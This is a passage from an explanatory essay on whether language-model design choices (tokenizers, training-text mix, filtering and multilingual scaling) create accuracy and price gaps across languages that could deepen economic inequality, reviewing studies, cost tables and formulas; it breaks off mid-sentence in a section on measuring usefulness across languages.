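# How language-model design affects which social groups benefit, and whether this feeds inequality

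## The 2021 argument and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots, translation tools and many other products run on such models. The models make more mistakes in Nepali than in English, and more with some dialects than with the standard form of the same language. These differences are partly due to design choices. A design choice is a decision by a model's maker, such as what text to train on or how to split it, that affects how well the model serves different people.

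Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew an economic conclusion from these gaps in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes 21 risks, including lower accuracy for some social groups and unequal access to the technology's benefits. The researchers link these two risks through application developers, the people or firms that build products on top of a language model, often one that another company made. Developers may find it easier to build for groups for whom the model makes fewer errors. Other groups could then end up with fewer good applications, and developers who want to serve them are limited by the underlying model. This "may create a feedback loop whereby poorer populations are less able to benefit". A feedback loop is a process whose result strengthens its own cause. They add that the loop would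 fit a wider trend, citing a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the claim that technological progress is the biggest single driver of rising global income inequality.

The whole argument takes up one paragraph. It contains at least five claims, and evidence can support some of them while undermining others.

1. Design choices cause accuracy gaps. The evidence comes from tokenizers (the components that split text into pieces), from the amount of training text in each language, and from the treatment of African American English.
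2. Accuracy gaps steer application developers toward groups that models already serve well. Makers of medicines, groceries and seeds face a similar choice of whom to build for, and their record offers a comparison. Farm and health advisers in languages that models handle badly provide a more direct test.
3. Fewer good products mean less use and less benefit. Country figures on AI use bear on this, as do field trials that gave AI tools to poorer users.
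4. Low use keeps accuracy low. Here the evidence concerns users who leave a service that fails them, and online text that degrades.
5. The result adds to income inequality. The IMF study bears on this claim, and so do the field trials, since they show who gains most.

The fourth claim in the 2021 text asserts a loop but doesn't explain how poor service today makes the model worse, or keeps it bad, tomorrow. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which poor performance discourages people from using their language online, so they write less there and the next model has less text to learn from. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on speakers of underrepresented languages, describes the favourable side of the loop, in which more data makes better models, which attract more users, research money and development. These mechanisms are different,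 because a language could miss out on investment even if its speakers kept writing online as much as ever.

The text also switches, without explanation, from groups for whom the model is less accurate to "poorer populations". The two overlap but are not the same. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) classifies the overwhelming majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages as low-resource, and reports that even Spanish, French and Mandarin have about a tenth as much web text as English. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but Weidinger and colleagues found no systematic effort to create labelled training data for it.

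The number of speakers also does not determine how many models a language gets. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) estimates that, among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models, and that the number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variation. The languages with far more models than their speaker numbers would predict are overwhelmingly European. This pattern suggests that wealth matters, but a count of models cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of accuracy, and it does not show how many models have become products.

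### How a model gets made and sold

The maker of a model makes many decisions before an application developer sees it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. First, developers and data workers collect text, mostly from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to balance topics and sources. At this stage, the maker makes choices about languages, both in collecting the text and in filtering it. The maker also chooses a tokenizer.

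Next comes the main training run, or pre-training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. For a sequence of three words, the probability of the whole is the product of three such predictions:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text in the collection becomes more probable. This objective doesn't take into account how many people speak each language, so a language with 80 million speakers but little text in the collection has little influence on the result unless the maker gives that text extra weight. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most application developers start from someone else's model.

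The maker then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or human ratings. Fine-tuning can turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant, or adapt it to a field such as radiology. The maker's choices at this stage include which languages the examples are in and who does the rating.

Finally, the maker adds an interface and safety filters and releases the result. Some makers publish the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Others keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive text back. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot designed by one company and powered by another company's model. The maker also chooses the price and terms of access, which Weidinger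 and colleagues name alongside training data and the model's architecture as things that determine which applications developers can build, and for whom.

This division of labour was less developed in 2021, when only a few research groups and application developers had access to the raw models, and the same organisation often trained a model and built the products. An argument about what independent developers choose to build applies to many more firms now.

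A developer can also improve on the model it starts from. *BYOL* (2026) sets out three routes, depending on how much text a language has. If there is plenty, fine-tuning is enough. If there is only a little, often noisy, the developer cleans and expands it and continues the pre-training. If there is almost none, the developer translates into a better-resourced language and back. One of the paper's examples is Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, where fewer than 4% of people speak English. Current models offer limited support for Chichewa. The limit that Weidinger and colleagues describe is therefore partly a matter of cost, since a developer can reduce it by paying for work that English doesn't require. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that translation, the cheapest route, can miss differences in meaning. A word may stand for a different concept in the other language, so a fluent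 answer may still not fit.

### Text by a group and text about it

Accuracy for a group can mean accuracy on language the group writes or speaks, or accuracy on text about the group, whoever is asking. A model may fall short in the first sense by working less well in Swahili than in French, or with African American English than with Standard American English. For the second, Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an account of Kurdish history compared with one of US history. The difference matters for the economic argument because the two failures affect different people. A Kenyan farmer who writes perfect English avoids the first but can still get poor advice on local seed.

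Gaps of the second kind can be very large. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The gap is smaller for geography. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about places around the world, found that eight of nine models answered more accurately about high-income regions than about low-income ones, by up to 5.8 points. When the testers gave the models the correct facts, the gap appeared in all nine and reached 9.0 points, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. However, the facts supplied for high-income regions were 1.4 times as long, which may explain part of the gap. With the facts supplied, eight of the nine models did best on a middle-income group of regions, so accuracy did not simply rise with income.

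In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of accuracy separately. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions needed no local knowledge, while others concerned the culture of the place where people speak the language. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that adjusts for question difficulty, then subtracted its ability in English from its ability in the local language.

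On the general questions, no model did better in the local language than in English. The average shortfall was 1.22 units for Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, and 0.54 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French as a group. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a shortfall of 1.22 lowers that chance to about 54%, and a shortfall of 0.54 lowers it to about 70%.

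On the cultural questions, the shortfall for Telugu and Nepali shrank by 0.95, to 0.27. That reduction is the advantage of asking about local matters in the local language, after adjusting for the model's weaker command of that language. Zhang and colleagues found such an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language. They conclude that weak results in a local language stem largely from poor command of the language and less from missing cultural knowledge. If so, improving a model's command of the language would let the model use cultural knowledge it already has. They compared languages rather than places, so they could not determine whether a model knows as much about Nepal as about the United States. They also excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so their results probably understate the gap for the weakest models.

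Ordinary use mixes the two kinds of accuracy. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions about the same place varied significantly with the language of the question. A single score for "Nepali" or "Ethiopia" may therefore combine both kinds of failure, and a developer who sees only the score will not know which one to fix.

A language's resource level also doesn't always match its speakers' income. Zhang and colleagues' grouping puts Greek on the same resource level as Bengali, and Dutch on the same level as Hindi. If developers considered only accuracy when deciding whom to serve, Greek speakers would have about as few products as Bengali speakers. But if they follow purchasing power, the accuracy gap may be more a result of low income than a cause of it.

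### Observed, anticipated and assumed

Weidinger and colleagues marked every risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", and marked unequal access as observed. That label fits part of what they included under unequal access. People plainly differ in their internet access, hardware and skills, and the accuracy gaps were already documented. The list of evidence at the end of the report has six references for lower performance by social group and one for unequal access. Weidinger and colleagues use "may" and "potentially" when they describe the steps about developers and the loop, and they warn in the same chapter that effects of this kind are "uncertain and difficult to forecast".

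The peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), is more careful. It keeps lower performance among the observed risks but moves unequal access to the anticipated risks, which nobody has yet observed in language models but which seem likely enough to merit attention. It also drops the step about product developers. A different form of the loop remains, in which poorer or more remote people lack the broadband or computing power to use tools such as virtual assistants, so wealthier groups get the economic gains. This loop does not depend on accuracy, so better training text would not stop it.

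Later writers have often been less cautious. *Structural Silence* states that the cycle "is self-reinforcing", and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* lists its loop among the implications of skewed training data without a "may". Both papers document the unequal starting position, but neither bases its claim about the loop on a measurement of it.

### The case that cheap general models help the poor

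The strongest objection to the 2021 argument is that a cheap general-purpose model could serve people for whom no one ever built anything. The argument assumes that benefits arrive through products that a developer designs for a particular group, but a chatbot that answers questions on any subject doesn't have to be designed for a group to help it. The economist Daniel Björkegren made this point early. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How might AI impact developing economies?* (2023), he argued that chatbots give almost free access to tailored expertise that poor people could never afford to hire.

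Björkegren has since gathered evidence from a study of about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone, who sent more than 40,000 messages to an AI system. In a conversation that OpenAI published, he said the average web page in the study took about 2.5 megabytes to load, which is a problem where data is expensive and connections are slow. A chatbot sends back only text. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* puts the cost of an AI response, including the cost of running the model, at 87% below that of a search result. In a blind comparison, 25 teachers recruited through an online panel rated the AI responses as better than the search results. Only 2% of the search results came from within Sierra Leone, so the web had not served these teachers well either.

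English is Sierra Leone's official language and the language of its schools, so the study tests the price of information more than a model's command of a low-resource language. It does show that a model for poor users should often be compared with the alternatives they have. A model that is worse in Krio than in English may still be more useful than an expensive web page or no adviser.

Others doubt that such gains will add up to much. Mousa (2026), in *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, grants that mobile phones transformed regions where fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline, but argues that poor countries stand to gain less from AI than rich ones. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), how much a country gains depends on which constraints hold it back and whether AI eases them. Good advice on fertiliser,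 for example, is of little use to a farmer who cannot afford any.

Björkegren and Mousa could both be right. If a chatbot raises a poor teacher's income by 2% and a rich consultant's by 10%, both are better off, but the gap between them grows. Weidinger and colleagues described risks and left benefits to separate work, so their argument covers only the gap. Testing it requires measuring both what poorer users gain compared with having no such tool and what they gain compared with everyone else.

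## Tokenizers: the same sentence at different prices

Developers who use a language model through an API usually pay for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's tokenizer determines how many tokens a sentence is split into, so a sentence in Yoruba can cost more than its English equivalent even if the model handles both equally well. Anyone with a copy of the tokenizer can count the difference, which makes the tokenizer the design choice whose effects are easiest to measure.

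### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and the vocabulary starts with 256 tokens, one for each value a byte can take. The maker then runs a simple procedure on a sample of text:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample.
2. Join the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
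3. Replace every occurrence of that pair in the sample with the new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If the first join turns "b" and "a" into "ba", and the second turns "ba" and "b" into "bab", then the five tokens of "babab" become three ("ba", "ba", "b") and then two ("ba", "bab").

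Rare text gets fewer joins. Suppose a sample contains the word "water" 90 times and its Swahili equivalent, "maji", 10 times. Every pair of adjacent letters in "water" occurs 90 times and every pair in "maji" only 10, so the first four joins are all used on "water". It is then a single token, while "maji" is still four. Three more joins would make "maji" a single token too, but it stays split if the tokenizer's maker stops at four. Real vocabularies are far larger, but they also have a limit, and common English strings take up much of the space.

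The writing system also affects how many tokens a sentence needs. Under the usual text-encoding standard, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Cyrillic letter two, and a Burmese letter three, so text in some scripts starts out in more pieces. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on equal amounts of text with the same content in different scripts. Balancing the text this way did not equalize token counts between scripts, even with the largest vocabulary they tried, 50,000 tokens.

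Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, show how the tokenizer of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, splits a simple greeting:

- English, 5 tokens: Have | a | great | day | !
- Portuguese, 8 tokens: Ten | ha | um | ó | t | imo | dia | !
- Italian, 9 tokens: Vi | aug | uro | una | bu | ona | giorn | ata | !

In Shan, a language of Myanmar, a single word for "you" takes nine tokens. The text sample used to build a tokenizer can also give it an odd vocabulary. The older GPT-2 tokenizer has one token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from a web shop's code, but splits the common Arabic word for "why" into separate letters.

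### The 2023 studies

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that translators had put into 200 languages. They measured each language's token premium, which is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English equivalent needs. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium was about 1.5 for Portuguese, 3 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. Even tokenizers made for French, German and Vietnamese split English into fewer tokens than any other language except the one they were made for.

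To see how this affected bills, Ahia and colleagues ran OpenAI's model on tasks in 22 languages. Some, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. The model could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, so most of the test articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room in the prompt for even one worked example. Such examples improved the results in most languages where they fitted.

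They concluded that many speakers paid more for poorer results, and that these speakers tended to live in less developed countries. The evidence on price is firmer than the evidence on results, which is mixed. On all three tasks they analysed, cost was higher for languages whose main country scored lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (correlations of −0.41 to −0.60). In fact-checking, the languages that cost more also got worse answers (a correlation of about −0.6). In two summarising tasks the link was weak, and its direction depended on which correlation measure they used.

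### The August 2026 audit

In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) asked what the premium would mean for a programming tutor. They wrote 120 items like those a beginner learning Python would see: 35 short phrases such as error messages, 50 brief explanations and 35 longer pieces of teaching. They then translated the items from English into five other languages and counted the tokens with three tokenizers, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and two from models with open weights.

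| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

A school might run an open model on its own computers to save money or because its connection is poor. This avoids the API bill, but with these two models the same text would take about 4.5 times as many tokens in Bengali as in English, and processing them takes more memory and time.

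Yoruba has the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which is unusual for a language written in the Latin alphabet. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) plots the premium against the number of speakers and shows that smaller languages in Latin script stay well tokenized, while those in other scripts have steep premiums. Roy and colleagues suggest that Yoruba is an exception because the vocabulary contains few tokens with its tone marks and the dots under some of its letters.

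Roy and colleagues use three formulas. The first is the premium, which they calculate for each item and then average:

P = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English

The second concerns the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. If the window holds W tokens, the amount of content that fits, measured in English tokens, is:

effective window = W ÷ P

The third gives the extra cost of 1,000 requests, where p is the price per input token and n is the average length of a request in English:

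extra cost = 1,000 × p × n × (P − 1)

A 128,000-token window holds as much Yoruba text as a window of about 54,000 tokens (128,000 ÷ 2.37) holds in English, so a tutor working in Yoruba can use less than half as much of the earlier conversation as one working in English. If the replies are also in Yoruba and have the same premium, each exchange costs 2.37 times as much as in English. The difference in dollars is small here because the items average only about 50 tokens in English. At $2.50 per million input tokens, the extra cost is 18 cents per 1,000 requests.

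Bengali and Hindi speakers checked the audit's translations into their languages, but the Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba versions were machine translations that Roy and colleagues checked only for obvious failures. A clumsy translation may be longer than what a Yoruba teacher would write. The sample is small and covers one subject. It also contains some English, because programmers leave names such as "TypeError" untranslated, and this lowers the premium. Among Bengali items with little English, the premium was between 1.79 and 2.11, depending on the item's length.

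*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has official or carefully reviewed translations. With the same GPT-4o tokenizer, the premium was 1.69 for Bengali and 3.14 for Yoruba. Câmara founded a company that develops language models and so has an interest in the result, but the tokenizers and the text are public. Given this result, the audit's figure for Yoruba is more likely too low than too high, at least for prose without code.

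The two open tokenizers were already old when the audit appeared, since Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. GPT-4o's tokenizer also dates from 2024, but OpenAI kept it for the GPT-5 models.

### What a premium does to a developer's margin

The same premium hurts a developer much more if the customers are poor. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) prices a hypothetical customer-support service whose chats each use 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. At GPT-4o's prices, each chat costs 0.6 cents in English and, with the audit's premium for Yoruba, 1.42 cents in Yoruba.

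Suppose a subscriber has 100 such chats a month, and the developer has no other costs. The table shows what the developer has left each month if the subscriber pays $5, and if the subscriber can afford only $1.50.

| Language of the chats | Cost of the model | Left from $5.00 | Left from $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $0.60 | $4.40 | $0.90 |
| Yoruba, premium 2.37 | $1.42 | $3.58 | $0.08 |
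| Yoruba, premium 3.14 | $1.88 | $3.12 | −$0.38 |

A premium of 2.37 removes about a fifth of the developer's margin on the richer subscriber, who pays $5, and nine-tenths of the margin on the poorer one, who pays $1.50. The developer breaks even when the premium equals the subscription divided by the cost of the model in English, which is 8.3 for the richer subscriber and 2.5 for the poorer one. If developers do choose their customers by margin, this creates the kind of pressure on which the 2021 argument depends.

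In real services, instructions that the developer writes in English and sends with every chat take the same number of tokens whatever the user's language, which narrows the gap. Many people also type in Latin letters instead of their language's native script. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer had a premium of 1.57 for formal Hindi but 1.28 for Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type in Latin letters.

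### Do falling prices and larger vocabularies solve the problem?

For short chats, cheap models mostly solve this problem. GPT-5 mini uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so the proportional premium is unchanged, but at its November 2026 prices 100 English chats cost 10 cents and 100 Yoruba chats cost 24 cents. The developer keeps $1.40 of the $1.50 subscription from an English user and $1.26 from a Yoruba user. The premium therefore reduces the margin by a tenth, compared with nine-tenths on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues also found that prices differ more between models than between most languages on one model. The support service in their study would cost about 16 times as much in English on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, a model built for Indian languages.

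Switching to a cheaper model helps only if that model is good enough in the language, which is less likely where training text is scarce. It also helps less with long tasks. Many programs send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the total number of tokens, and with it the dollar gap between languages, grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Some providers also charge more for long prompts. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated a task that adds 5,000 English tokens, or the equivalent French text, at each turn. It used the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double above 200,000 tokens. Because the French text needed 1.41 times as many tokens, it reached the higher price at turn 29, while the English text reached it at turn 41. In between, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one. The simulation left out the discount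 that many providers offer for storing and reusing earlier text, which would reduce these costs. Lower prices also don't increase how much text fits in the context window.

Larger vocabularies have helped some languages a lot and others hardly at all. OpenAI increased its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 to 200,000 for GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues found that the premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 12.48 to 5.01 for Odia, an official language of India, but rose from 12.76 to 13.72 for Santali in its own script.

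*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers and found that how the maker allocates a vocabulary matters more than its size. Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000 tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss has 200,000, but they compress text about equally well on average across languages. Recent tokenizers have become almost equally good at handling programming code, but they still differ widely on human languages.

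Serval measured tokenizers in wide use in 2026 on a set of translated news articles. The results for five languages show how much depends on the maker:

| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
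| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The OpenAI column applies to GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models, and the DeepSeek column to V3 and V4. Across 124 translations, the median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Serval also tested the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, but only for French (a premium of 1.45) and Chinese (1.15). This tokenizer splits all text more finely than the others do. It split the English articles into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others, so a developer comparing providers has to compare the price per document rather than per token.

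The premium is also less closely linked to poverty in the newer figures. In Câmara's measurements with GPT-4o's tokenizer, it was 1.42 for Swahili and 1.47 for Kinyarwanda, close to French at 1.32 and well below Japanese at 1.91. The highest premiums are now limited to particular languages, such as Amharic (6.76). Speakers of those languages are mostly poor, but many other poor people write in languages with a modest premium.

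### Fairer tokenizers and their costs

A language's premium depends on the tokenizer. Santali's is 13.72 with one tokenizer, but Arimbur and colleagues measured it at 1.81 with the tokenizer of Sarvam's newer models.

Foroutan and colleagues propose a general method, parity-aware byte-pair encoding. Before each join, it checks which language needs the most tokens for the same content, then joins the most frequent pair in that language's text. In the earlier example, four joins would leave "water" and "maji" in two or three pieces each, instead of one piece for "water" and four for "maji". The method needs a small set of translated sentences to compare the languages.

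In a test on 30 languages, parity-aware vocabularies reduced the inequality between token counts and barely changed average compression. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens, fell from 0.064 to 0.007. Models with 3 billion parameters were then trained with ordinary and parity-aware vocabularies, and the differences in their accuracy across 22 languages were mostly within the margin of error. The parity-aware models used a compromise version that makes half of its joins the ordinary way and has a Gini coefficient of 0.015 to 0.019, so the accuracy test doesn't cover the fairest version.

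In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) found clearer drawbacks to a parity-aware vocabulary. They trained small models on the same text in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, changing only how the text was split. The parity-aware vocabulary lowered the average premium from 1.73 to 1.24. Training took 87 hours instead of 68 because the text, about 90% of it English, was split into more tokens. Scores on three English tests were 0.8 to 2.2 points lower. Translation into the other languages, whose speakers benefited from the lower premium, also got worse, falling from 13.4 to 11.4 on a 100-point scale.

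Working directly with bytes removes the need for a vocabulary, but scripts that need three bytes per letter remain at a disadvantage. Petrov and colleagues found premiums of up to 3.94 for a byte-level model. The Byte Latent Transformer, a newer design that groups bytes by how predictable they are, had the highest average premium, 2.87, of the four methods Lee and colleagues compared. Another of the four, which assigns short codes to meaningful parts of words, reduced the premium to 1.23 and translated best, but took 300 hours to train.

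Developers may be able to drop some English tokens without making English text much longer. Petrov and colleagues calculated that with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would need only 10% more tokens, because most of the other tokens stand for rare strings. But vocabulary space given to one language is not available to another. Serval's vocabulary is the same size as Mistral's but is devoted to French, English and code. French text needed 13% fewer tokens than with Mistral's, while Spanish needed 30% more and German 38% more.

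An application developer can do little about this, because a model learns what each token means during training and a new tokenizer therefore requires at least partial retraining. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, but the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

A provider could keep the same tokenizer and charge by the character instead. Petrov and colleagues object that this is unfair too, since Burmese needs about four times as many characters as Cantonese. But by their own figures, the highest premium relative to English would fall from 15 to 1.42. The provider would still have to process every token, so it would be using income from some languages to subsidise others. Shan users would still be able to fit only as much text in the context window as before.

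## Training text: why accuracy differs between languages

How accurately a model handles a language depends largely on the text it was trained on, and most of that text is in a few languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online. In *Why AI Performance Varies Across Languages*, the newsletter writer priankr puts the number of English speakers at 1.52 billion, less than a fifth of the world's population.

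The differences are far larger for languages with little text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on a web collection covering more than 400 languages. After cleaning, the collection has about 9 trillion characters of English and 8.5 million of the median language, roughly the length of 17 novels.

Researchers often describe these differences with a scale from Joshi and colleagues (2020), who put languages into six classes according to how much labelled and unlabelled text each has. Unlabelled text is ordinary writing, such as web pages, and developers use it for pre-training. Labelled text includes the right answer, such as a sentence with its translation, and developers need it for fine-tuning and testing. A language can have a fair amount of unlabelled text but little labelled text. Swahili has 200 million speakers by priankr's count, but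 far less labelled text than that number would suggest.

### How much of each language to include

Developers can choose a mix of languages that differs from the web's. Only 8% of the training tokens for Llama 3, Meta's open model of 2024, were in languages other than English. For Apertus, a model from Swiss public research institutions, the share was about 40%. Its training collection has 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about ten times as many languages as in the most multilingual open models before it (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025).

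The next stage, fine-tuning, covers far fewer languages. The fine-tuning examples for Apertus are in 149 languages, so the model was trained on some text in more than 1,600 others but on no examples of how to answer a user in them. One of the fine-tuning sets is for Romansh, a Swiss minority language with only tens of thousands of speakers. Even a very small language can get fine-tuning examples if a well-funded institution takes an interest in it.

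The newer *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives some idea of what a broader training mix achieves. On English knowledge tests, its model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 13 points below Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model of similar size. On multilingual and cultural tests, it was only two or three points behind. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training mix may not fully explain the smaller gap.

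A maker can also raise a language's share by running the same text through training several times, but each repeat teaches the model less. Longpre and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text with this formula:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the amount of distinct text, D is the total amount the model reads, including repeats, and λ determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ were 0.5, four passes through a text would be worth about 2.5 times its length in fresh text, and more passes could never raise that above 3 times. In the experiments, heavy repetition was already reducing the returns on Hindi and Swahili text. Giving a low-resource language extra weight therefore helps only up to a point, and after that somebody has to find or write more text.

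### What filters remove

Cleaning web text removes a larger share of documents in small languages than in English. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, cleaning halved the number of English documents, from 3.6 billion to 1.8 billion. The median number of documents per language fell by 93%, from 21,600 to 1,500.

Much of the text the filters removed was probably in the wrong language. Suppose language-identification software mistakes one English page in a million for a particular small language. With 3.6 billion English pages, it would add 3,600 of them to that language's data, more than twice as many pages as the median language has after cleaning. A developer who skipped the filters would train the model on a lot of mislabelled text. But a filter that works well for standard English may also discard good text that looks unusual, including text in dialects such as African American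 English.

Legal and ethical filters can also unintentionally reduce the training text for some languages. The Apertus team left out pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, and applied requests from January 2025 even to older copies of those pages. If only a handful of sites publish in a language, one such request can remove a large part of the text available in that language.

### Many languages in one model

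Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it through the model's loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. They fitted this equation:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in each language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited model, and A, B, α and β are constants. The exponents on K, φ and ψ, measure the effect of adding languages. The estimate for φ was 0.11, so a model needs more parameters as languages are added. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from the others.

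By this equation, a maker that wants to serve four times as many languages without making the model worse at any existing one needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total text. The text per language falls by 32% (2.74 ÷ 4 = 0.685). The computing required grows with the product of model size and total text, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original amount. Sharing a model therefore saves little computing, and a maker with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more languages and serving each one better.

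Some languages help each other much more than others. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on one language for 42 billion tokens. They then counted how many tokens a bilingual model, trained half on that language and half on another, needed to predict the first language equally well:

transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) ÷ 42 billion

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to match the monolingual model, it scores 0. It has then trained on 42 billion tokens in the first language, the same number as the monolingual model, so the second language has made no difference. A model that needs only 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, while one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5 because the second language hindered its learning of the first. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest.

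English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese also helped each other. Language pairs interfered with each other on average, but less when they shared a writing system (−0.23) than when they didn't (−0.39). Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Urdu's result fits this pattern because it uses a different script from Hindi, although the spoken languages are very close. Spanish text can help make up for a shortage of Catalan text, but a language without a well-resourced relative in the same script depends more on its own text.

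These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the mix of training text themselves. They show that the developer's choices affect how well a model predicts text in each language, but they don't measure accuracy on tasks. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, so it may be smaller in today's leading models.

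A developer who cares about only one language could avoid competition from other languages by training a separate model. Longpre and colleagues compared this with further training a multilingual model using the same amount of computing. The separate model did better only in training runs of at least 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Developers working in low-resource languages will therefore usually depend on the choices of whoever made the multilingual model.

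### The language a model reasons in

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps don't have to be in the user's language. A model can translate a Swahili question into English, work out the answer and translate it back, which lets it use what it learned from English text.

The research note *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026) reports that training models to reason had inconsistent effects across languages in early results from MMLU-ProX, a benchmark that uses the same exam questions in 29 languages. By October 2026, reasoning before answering added eight points to the score of *Apertus 1.5* on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages.

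Translation doesn't help every language equally. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a leaderboard for a shorter version of MMLU-ProX, lists scores for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with and without full translation. Translation raised the score from 74.1 to 77.8 in Arabic and from 73.9 to 76.3 in Korean. Bengali gained only half a point, about three of the 658 questions, and Japanese fell from 77.4 to 76.0. The intermediate steps also use more tokens, which raises the price.

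### Measuring usefulness across languages

Whether language technology serves the world well depends on how one counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that makes the choice explicit. They first define the usefulness, or utility, of a technology in language l as its performance divided by the best performance possible:

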